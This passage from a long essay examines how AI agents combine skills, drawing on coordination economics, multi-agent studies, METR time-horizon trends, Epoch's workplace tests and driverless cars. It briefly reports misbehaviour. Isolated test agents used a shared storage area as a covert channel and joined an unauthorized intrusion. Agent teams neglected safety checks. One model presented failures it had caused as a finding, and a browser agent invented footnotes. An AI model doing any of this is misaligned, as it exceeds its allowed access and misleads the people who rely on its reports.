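| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

The first task costs the same either way, but the next 999 cost about $1 trillion in total instead of $999 trillion. A task worth $20 billion to automate would never justify its own system, but it would be worth automating as soon as the general model existed. The economy would have almost no automation for years, then a great deal within a short time, which is lumpy innovation in Hanson's sense.

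Before starting, the developer has to expect enough customers to recover the cost of the model. Each $20 billion task leaves at most $19 billion after adaptation, so the developer would need at least 53 such tasks. The maker of electric motors faced a similar problem, because its investment also depended on what many other industries would do.

The argument holds only if the general model arrives all at once, but in practice developers release a series of models, each somewhat more general than the last. If the $999 billion paid for ten generations of models, and each generation could automate another hundred tasks, automation would rise in ten steps. The faster the generations followed one another, the more sudden the rise would look.

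The argument also requires adaptation to stay cheap for nearly every task. Training tasks usually cost $2,000 each, so a hundred of them for one kind of office job would cost $200,000, which is low enough to support the argument. But work that is hard to simulate, such as keeping a supplier's goodwill, could cost far more to adapt to and might remain unautomated long after other work.

A general model can still lead to specialized products, because large models cost more to run. Say a general model translates a page for 10 cents, and a small model that only translates does it for 1 cent. If the small model costs $1 million to make, it pays for itself after about 11 million pages. A translation company would probably want the small model, while someone who needed help running a business might want the most general model available.

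### What language models did to the forecast

Drexler published his report in January 2019, about a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, a forerunner of today's language models. In a 2023 reassessment, he wrote that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services. Instead, a single general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions.

He still thought the services model fit the facts fairly well. Developers were adapting general models to particular roles with further training and written instructions, so generality had made specialization easier. But he conceded that general agents might be more directly within reach than he had thought. Language models had also weakened his argument that a single system with such broad abilities would be too complicated to build. He still saw no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to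 an equally capable arrangement of agents with narrower tasks.

The forecast was more accurate about how people would use AI than about how developers would build it. People do run vast numbers of AI systems on limited jobs, but a few companies train the general models that most of these systems use. Relying on general models removes much of the integration work that separately built services would have needed.

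The difficulty returns when a job is too large for one agent, or when agents work for different people. Developers then have to make agents work together, even if each is quite general by itself. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" with greater collective abilities than any one model. Like Drexler, they treat general ability as a property of the group, but the members are now agents.

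### Competence and coordination

In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay published by Google DeepMind's institute in October 2026, Imas, Koh and Legg argue that the economic effects of AI depend on how well it works in organizations. They distinguish competence (skill at particular work, such as coding or writing) from coordination (the ability to work well with others). Coordination includes communicating clearly, sharing norms and having compatible aims. Large economic changes come when AI crosses a threshold in one or both.

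Their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), illustrates this with a formula for a firm of *m* workers, who may be people or copies of an AI:

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

*L* is the firm's competence and *c* is its workers' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last term is the net loss from working together, which grows with the firm's size as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers. This best size is 6 workers when *c* is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. When *c* is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Raising competence makes a firm more productive but doesn't change its best size.

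The paper measures competence with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that one weak skill pulls down sharply. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. Six such people produce 13.8 units each.

An AI with competence of about 1.7 and coordination of about 0.78 matches the average person tested alone. A firm made up only of this AI works best with seven copies and produces about 4.9 units per copy. All the copies have the same weaknesses, so adding more doesn't make up for them. An AI can therefore match the average individual and still perform much worse than a team of specialists.

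Some evidence supports the assumption that people's abilities are uneven in useful ways. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀*, reports that the team tested 100 people on six fields, including mathematics, science and culture. A person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another, and pairs chosen for complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

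Imas and colleagues call an AI "supercompetent" if it beats every person at every productive skill, and "supercooperative" if its coordination passes 1. A supercompetent AI makes production cheaper, but in the example each of its firms still works best with about seven copies of it. A supercooperative AI could let one giant AI firm take over a large market, even if its other skills were modest. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for an AI that meets both definitions and also coordinates better than every person.

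Once coordination passes the threshold of 1, the market changes faster than productivity does. At 1.04, a firm of a million copies produces only about 1.7 times as much per copy as it would at exactly 1, but it could still undercut every smaller firm, so the market concentrates. The specific numbers shouldn't be read as predictions, since Imas and colleagues call the formula a little ad hoc and say their scenarios aren't forecasts.

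They use the model to suggest that very capable AI has had so little economic effect because current systems are competent but coordinate poorly. The 2026 surveys, in which most firms reported no change in productivity, fit this explanation and slow adoption equally well. The model can't show which explanation is right, because it compares economies in which firms have already finished reorganizing.

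### Teams of agents at work

If coordination is a separate ability, improving individual agents won't necessarily produce a good team. The most impressive teams of agents so far have worked in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. A month later, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

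Mathematics of this kind suits a team unusually well. The human proofs already divide into smaller results, each with an exact statement. Once the checking program accepts a proof of one result, any other agent can use that result without trusting the agent that wrote the proof. People also directed both projects, so the projects don't show that agents can organize work on this scale alone.

Elsewhere, adding agents brings smaller gains. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. By these estimates, doubling the number of agents raises output by 39 to 60%, and a hundred agents produce 9 to 23 times as much as one. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using a team. Imas and colleagues also cite research in which extra agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning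 by 39 to 70%. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that could work for longer.

Imas and colleagues suggest that copies of one model could eventually coordinate better than people, because they share the same internal representations and can pass on their complete working files. But similarity can also be a handicap. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road. The people came closer to an even split as a group, possibly because their individual habits varied, though the experiment did not isolate that cause. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. A collection of services built on one foundation model could have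 the same problem.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that responsibility can also get lost when agents divide up a job. They asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how to balance safety against cost.

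In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so the gap did not consistently grow or shrink as models became more capable.

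Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was a written safety specification and one agent with the authority to fix any part of the program. The teams' programs were cheaper, though, because they missed more cases. Dividing the work led to a different decision than a single agent would have made.

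*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that worked for different users and had no common goal. It used requests that current models could handle individually, so that failures would mostly reflect poor coordination. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents for each researcher achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

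More communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic where agents tried to book urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them, counting only the episodes that both kinds of team ran. Even without direct messages, agents could leave information in shared patient notes. Agents that had information showing a patient was urgent often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

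Some of these failures were easy to fix. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent achieved without the new instructions. In the computing-budget setting, adding a team leader helped at every team size. These small fixes suggest that much of the missing coordination would take little work to add. But each setting needed a different fix, and the researchers first had to find out what was going wrong.

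Agents can also coordinate well for a purpose that nobody gave them. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of coordination because the agents abandoned their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents still organized themselves without a channel built for the purpose, so agents' poor results elsewhere may partly reflect a lack of direction.

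A more general remedy would be a set of rules that lets agents learn to divide work in many settings. Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed something similar in 1988, with programs as small modules that owned resources and traded services. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a recent system with market-like rules. Agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialize. The researchers have tried it on mathematics, finance, scientific research, hardware design and the coordination of computing systems. If rules like these also worked on jobs the agents had never practiced, developers could avoid designing a new team for every kind of work.

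## Do agents lag behind their component skills?

An agent can fall far behind its component skills simply because errors accumulate over many steps. If it gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, it finishes a job of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. The formula assumes that every mistake ruins the job and that the steps are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The table gives the share of jobs finished.

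| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would score well on a test of single steps but would almost never finish a 100-step job. If developers halved its error rate every six months, then over eighteen months its single-step score would rise from 95% to 97.5%, 98.75% and 99.4%, while the share of 100-step jobs it finished would rise from 0.6% to 8%, 28% and 53%. Somebody who saw only the finished jobs might suspect a breakthrough, even though the agent's component skills had improved at a steady rate.

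Each halving of the error rate also doubles the length of job the agent has an even chance of completing, from about 14 steps to 27 and then 55. Steady progress in the component skills can therefore produce exponential growth in the length of job the agent can do.

Some agents notice and repair their own mistakes without a scaffold prompting them to retry. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs none of its mistakes finishes 0.6% of 100-step jobs. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, it finishes 61%, and if it repairs 98%, it finishes 90%. A test that scored only the first attempt at each step would give all three agents the same score, because it wouldn't measure their ability to repair mistakes.

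Mistakes also tend to cluster, for example when an agent misunderstands one tool. If it gets 80% of steps right in the quarter of jobs that need the tool and every step right in the others, it still gets 95% of steps right on average, but it finishes 75% of 100-step jobs.

Successes and failures cluster considerably in records of real runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at 228 software tasks. They found that 83% of the sets of attempts were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and success depended only on the AI and on how long the task takes people.

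The data came from METR, which describes a similar pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times per task. If GPT-5 had had an independent 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of these tasks.

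Many failures therefore recur on the same tasks, and retrying doesn't help much. This weakly suggests that the agents lack something those tasks require, since random slips between skills would produce more mixed results. But a faulty scaffold can also make an agent fail every time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

To finish one of METR's tasks, an agent has to read files, make a plan, run tools and correct its mistakes, so its time horizon depends on how well it combines these skills. The tasks are mostly software work, so the horizon is a poorer guide to jobs that require the agent to look at a screen.

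METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI agent then attempts the tasks, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

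METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

*P* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. *α* reflects the agent's ability, and *β* determines how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *P* is one half.

In an invented example, an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its odds are even on a two-hour task, one to two (33%) on a four-hour task, and one to four (20%) on an eight-hour task. Its chance of success rises to 67% at one hour and 80% at half an hour. A business that wanted 99% reliability would have to keep to tasks of about 73 seconds. An agent with an impressive 50% horizon can therefore still be too unreliable to handle payments unsupervised.

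METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at much the same rate, so METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend.

In METR's measure, a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one, because a thousand people could split them up. For long tasks, METR wants work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A long time horizon is therefore better evidence of sustained work than a long list of easy jobs would be.

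### The trend from 2025 to November 2026

In its first estimate, published in March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 managed tasks of around two seconds. GPT-4, released in 2023, reached about four minutes, and o3 reached about two hours in 2025.

In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new figures mostly fell within the earlier margins of error, but the recent trend looked steeper. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget and could no longer be scaled up so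 fast.

Models then became too capable for the tasks to measure them precisely. Most of the tasks behind the original estimate had taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). That month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to the shortage of long tasks and to guesswork in many of their human completion times. When an agent solves nearly all the tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on a handful of long ones. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

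In November, Kinniment and colleagues used an expanded collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks, so they could measure horizons of about a working week. Faisal, citing the technology outlet The Information, names GPT-6 Astra among the models at that level. Hereports that horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, so the slowdown that the forum post predicted had not happened.

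Informed forecasters had expected shorter horizons. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) projected horizons of roughly one day by the end of the year.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, so a horizon estimated at a 40-hour week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That error wouldn't affect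 the growth rate, because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

### Whether a tenfold increase always means the same thing

METR fitted its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Their curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's collection was not much harder for AI than a two-minute one.

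A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes had similar chances of success at any given task length.

This weakens the evidence for fast progress in the years when the best models were in that range. It can't explain the acceleration of 2025 and 2026, because o3 had already reached two hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they charted a plain measure of ability without converting it into hours, their chart almost matched METR's original.

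Their warning about longer tasks matters more now. The tasks they studied went up to about 30 hours, less than a working week, and they see no reason why longer ones should follow the same line. Another flat stretch would make the latest gains look larger than they are, and a steep one would make them look smaller.

### Work that passes the test and still needs correcting

METR found in a 2025 paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up work that their performance dropped substantially when it was scored "holistically rather than algorithmically". An algorithmic score for software depends on whether it passes a set of tests, while a holistic score also depends on whether someone could use the software as it stands.

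Software maintainers apply that higher standard. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They objected to poor code and broken project conventions. Maintainers also send back changes written by people, so the rejection rate overstates the gap between agents and human programmers unless it is compared with the rate for human-written changes.

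Epoch AI has applied the same standard to its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-center research and the design of experiments. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt with no help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

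In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded AI models' work on a set of tasks against a list of requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. Models did best at coding and data analysis and worst where the work required judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 used the examples it was shown but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

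In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Any current model can explain what happens when a length limit is too low, but Astra did not apply that knowledge to a result that should have made it suspicious.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points more. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

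These averages may not show how close the models are to producing usable work. If a report must meet ten requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time produces an acceptable report about 1.3% of the time. At 82% it succeeds 14% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60%. This calculation assumes that the requirements are equally hard, but Hong and colleagues suspect that models mostly meet the easy ones.

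The test also leaves out work that AI already does well. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep dropping tasks for this reason, scores will stay below 100% even as AI takes over more of the job.

Whole freelance projects are harder still. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a paying client would accept an agent's work on projects such as architectural drawings, animation and web apps. The best agent automated 2.5% of them when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that gain came from better scaffolds.

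A commenter on Hong and colleagues' post attributes 45.6% of the failures on the index to work below a professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. Work below standard suggests the agent can't draw or edit well enough, but an incomplete or malformed file could mean it had the skill and lost track of the job.

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Both statements can be true only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful.

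OpenAI reported a similar gap in its own data that week. Its models did worse on tasks employees had assigned them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to stay hard to establish because no program can score it.

### Reading a screen, planning and clicking

Computer use combines perception, planning and action more directly than programming does. In the OSWorld benchmark, an agent operates ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. On the original 2024 version, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. The two versions have different tasks, so Astra's score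 doesn't show that it has caught up with people.

Finding an integration lag in such scores would require knowing when screen reading, planning and tool use each became good enough. These dates are not clear-cut, but the skills plainly matured at different times. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, a collection of realistic office tasks with clear instructions and a definite product. That same month, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho found that agents still could not publish a finished article.

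The publishing job takes a person about two hours. It involves copying text from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website, then fixing the tables, images and footnotes. Claude, working in a web browser, opened the File menu and reported that no window had appeared, although Ho could see it. In a second attempt, it scrolled through the document, reading one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

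An agent that fails to see an open window has a perception problem, which better planning would not fix. Other measurements also suggest that screen work lagged behind other skills. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in METR's main results and were doubling about twice a year. At that rate, visual computer use was roughly three years behind.

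Much of the delay in computer use therefore came before the integration lag had properly begun, because one component was not ready. Ho gave agents a 10% chance of doing the whole publishing job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. These dates may prove too late, because Ho greatly underestimated how long METR's horizons would be by now.

A more recent measurement comes from Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. In Epoch's benchmark, agents play it by looking at the screen and clicking. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. The reliability arithmetic predicts that steady improvement can produce this kind of sudden rise, though there are other possible causes.

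At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of games, while the best human players win about 85%. The screen looks much the same as at the easier setting, and the agent clicks on the same things. Poor screen reading alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Astra does worse at the hardest setting, and weaker strategy is the more natural explanation. However, small errors also matter more at this setting, so a misclick that does little harm in an easy game might lose a hard one.

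Familiarity with the game does not seem to explain the results either. Models know less about the sequel, which came out in 2026, and Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting. Top players win about 95% at that setting, which is easier than the original's hardest one.

### Failed integration or a missing component

If a list of component skills is incomplete, an agent that lacks one of the unlisted skills will look as if it has failed to integrate the listed ones. A list of perception, planning, memory and tool use is short compared with Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for measuring progress toward AGI, which has ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, including knowing when one might be wrong. Executive functions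 include planning, switching between approaches and holding back a habitual response.

On the longer list, Astra's mistake with the length limit looks like weak metacognition. The small models that kept using an outdated invoice after receiving a correction may have had weak executive functions. Choosing what to leave out of a chart does not fit neatly under any of the ten headings, though it surely draws on reasoning, learning from examples and some idea of what will confuse readers.

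The disagreement is partly about whether to call metacognition a component skill. People who do will say that agents lack a component, while people who don't will say that agents fail to integrate the components they have. It is still a factual question whether an agent would judge the result correctly if asked directly. If it would, it has the ability but doesn't use it at the right time. Otherwise, it lacks an ability that better coordination of its other skills can't supply.

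Some evidence suggests that models' judgment itself is weak. In METR's update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task without a long series of actions in which they could lose track. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people when they only had to compare finished pieces. The game-console case also fits, since Kimi kept repeating the same bad comparison after the scaffold had prompted it to check its work.

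Agents also seem to fall short in memory and learning. The projects that rejected AI-written changes had conventions that a regular contributor would have picked up over months. METR's horizons are also based on human completion times that are closer to a newcomer's than to an experienced employee's. If someone who knows a company can do in 10 hours what takes a newcomer 40, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would be doing about 10 hours of that person's work. A written guide might supply some of the missing context, but Epoch gave its models about as much context as a new employee gets, and they still fell short.

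Agents also sometimes fail to use an ability they have. Rodionov's agent had a written rule for restarting a game but applied it badly. Small models often submitted their work after an unclear reply without looking at the record, although they could read one.

On balance, failed integration explains less than half of the gap in computer work. When a program can check the result, agents combine reading, planning and tool use well enough to finish software tasks of about a week at least half the time. They fall short mainly where nobody has specified what good work looks like, and they also do badly there when they only have to judge work. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from different models doing different tasks.

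### An experiment that would tell them apart

A fairer test would use the same agent and the same jobs throughout. Researchers could begin with 100 batches of invoices that include misread digits, late corrections and unclear replies. They would then test each skill separately on the screens, documents and decisions from these jobs, with people as a comparison. Ordinary benchmarks are unsuitable because a model that reads clean invoices perfectly may still fail on stained ones.

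The agent would then do the whole jobs several times, each time with a different kind of help. In the invented figures below, people finish 90 of the 100 batches and the agent finishes 50 without help.

| Help for the agent | Batches finished if judgment is missing | Batches finished if the agent has judgment but doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| An exact transcript of every screen | 53 | 53 |
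| Complete notes on everything so far | 55 | 55 |
| A person's verdict on each result | 84 | 84 |
| A reminder to stop and check, with no hint of what is wrong | 54 | 81 |

Giving the agent the transcript would reveal a weakness in perception, and giving it the notes would reveal one in memory. If either raised the agent's score to nearly 90, researchers could stop testing. A person's verdict supplies the judgment and also tells the agent when to use it, so it would help whichever of the two the agent lacks.

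The reminder distinguishes between the two explanations. An agent that can recognize a bad result will find the error when reminded to check, while one that can't will still miss it. Researchers would also have to give reminders when nothing had gone wrong, so that a reminder didn't itself reveal an error.

They should check the answer with a second exercise, in which the agent reviews finished batches from other runs, half of them with a planted error, and flags the ones that need another look. If it did this as well as people but missed the same kinds of errors in its own work, the fault would lie in integration. If it did badly at both, developers would have to improve its judgment before combining its skills better could help much.

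Running the experiment several times per job would show whether the agent fails on the same batches each time, and whether the reminders prevent those repeated failures or only the ones that happen by chance.

Invoices suit this design because researchers can plant the errors and therefore know the right answer. The experiment would be much harder to run on research plans or graphics, where experts may disagree about which version is better. Agents also currently have more trouble with that kind of work.

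## Robots and driverless cars as a test of integration

A driverless car has to see the road, predict what other road users will do, choose a path and steer along it, many times a second. Engineers have worked on combining these skills for far longer than they have built office agents, so the history of driverless cars shows what happens between a convincing demonstration and a dependable service.

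### From a desert race to half a million rides a week

In March 2004 the American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The course was 142 miles long, and the best entry covered a little over seven. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, led by Stanford University's entry. Six vehicles finished DARPA's third contest, held in November 2007 on the streets of a disused air base, where entrants had to merge, park and give way among moving traffic.

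Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and hired several veterans of these races. In October 2015, a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its cars. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a driver.

Waymo then grew rapidly. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. It passed 250,000 in April 2025 and reached 500,000 in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

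The length of the lag depends on which demonstration one finds convincing.

| Demonstration | Years until the public could ride without a driver | Years until 500,000 rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the desert course, 2005 | 15 | 20 |
| Driving among traffic on a closed base, 2007 | 13 | 18 |
| Carrying a passenger alone on public streets, 2015 | 5 | 10 |

The 2015 ride is a better starting point for measuring the integration lag than the usual one, the 2007 contest, because by 2015 the components were more clearly nearly ready. The 2007 contest had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and it took place several years before neural networks made computers much better at recognizing objects. Much of the 13-year wait was therefore spent with one component, perception, not yet good enough. Counting from 2015, the lag was about five years for wide, sunny suburban roads. For a dense city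 it was closer to nine, since Waymo didn't open its service to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024.

By 2026 the service had a strong safety record. Waymo reported in September that, across 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind a similar earlier figure had passed peer review, but that analysts note the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

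Driverless cars still need help from people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September in which remote staff assisted a car. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. An office agent that needed a person's help that often might still be very useful, but few people would say it works alone.

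### Separate modules and end-to-end driving

Most early driverless cars had a modular design. A perception module turned data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A prediction module estimated where each object would go, a planning module chose a path around them, and a control module turned the path into steering and braking. Engineers could test and repair each module separately.

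Like the early pipelines for software agents, this design can lose information at each handover. If perception labels a cyclist waiting at the curb as a parked bicycle, prediction will forecast that the bicycle stays still. Planning will then choose a path close to it, and the car may hit the cyclist even if control follows that path perfectly.

Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing the label, between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it had no track from which to see that Herzberg was crossing. The sensors had collected the necessary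 information, but the software lost it between perception and prediction. (The person at the wheel was also not watching the road, and the software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.)

In an end-to-end design, engineers train one neural network to turn sensor data into a driving path, much as developers now train software agents on whole tasks. When the network makes a mistake, engineers can't easily find the part responsible, and fixing it may change how the car behaves in other situations.

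The leading companies have moved toward end-to-end training, but not all of them have given up structure. Wayve, a British company, has favored the end-to-end design since it began in 2017. Tesla replaced most of its handwritten driving rules with a neural network in early 2024. In December 2025 Waymo described a system between the end-to-end and modular designs. Its parts exchange rich numerical summaries and engineers can train them together, but it also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the chosen path.

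Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's services doesn't show which design is better. Waymo said in October 2026 that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, about as much as Tesla's whole service area in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But Waymo started years earlier, and its cars use lidar and radar, while Tesla's don't.

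### From a menu of skills to joint training

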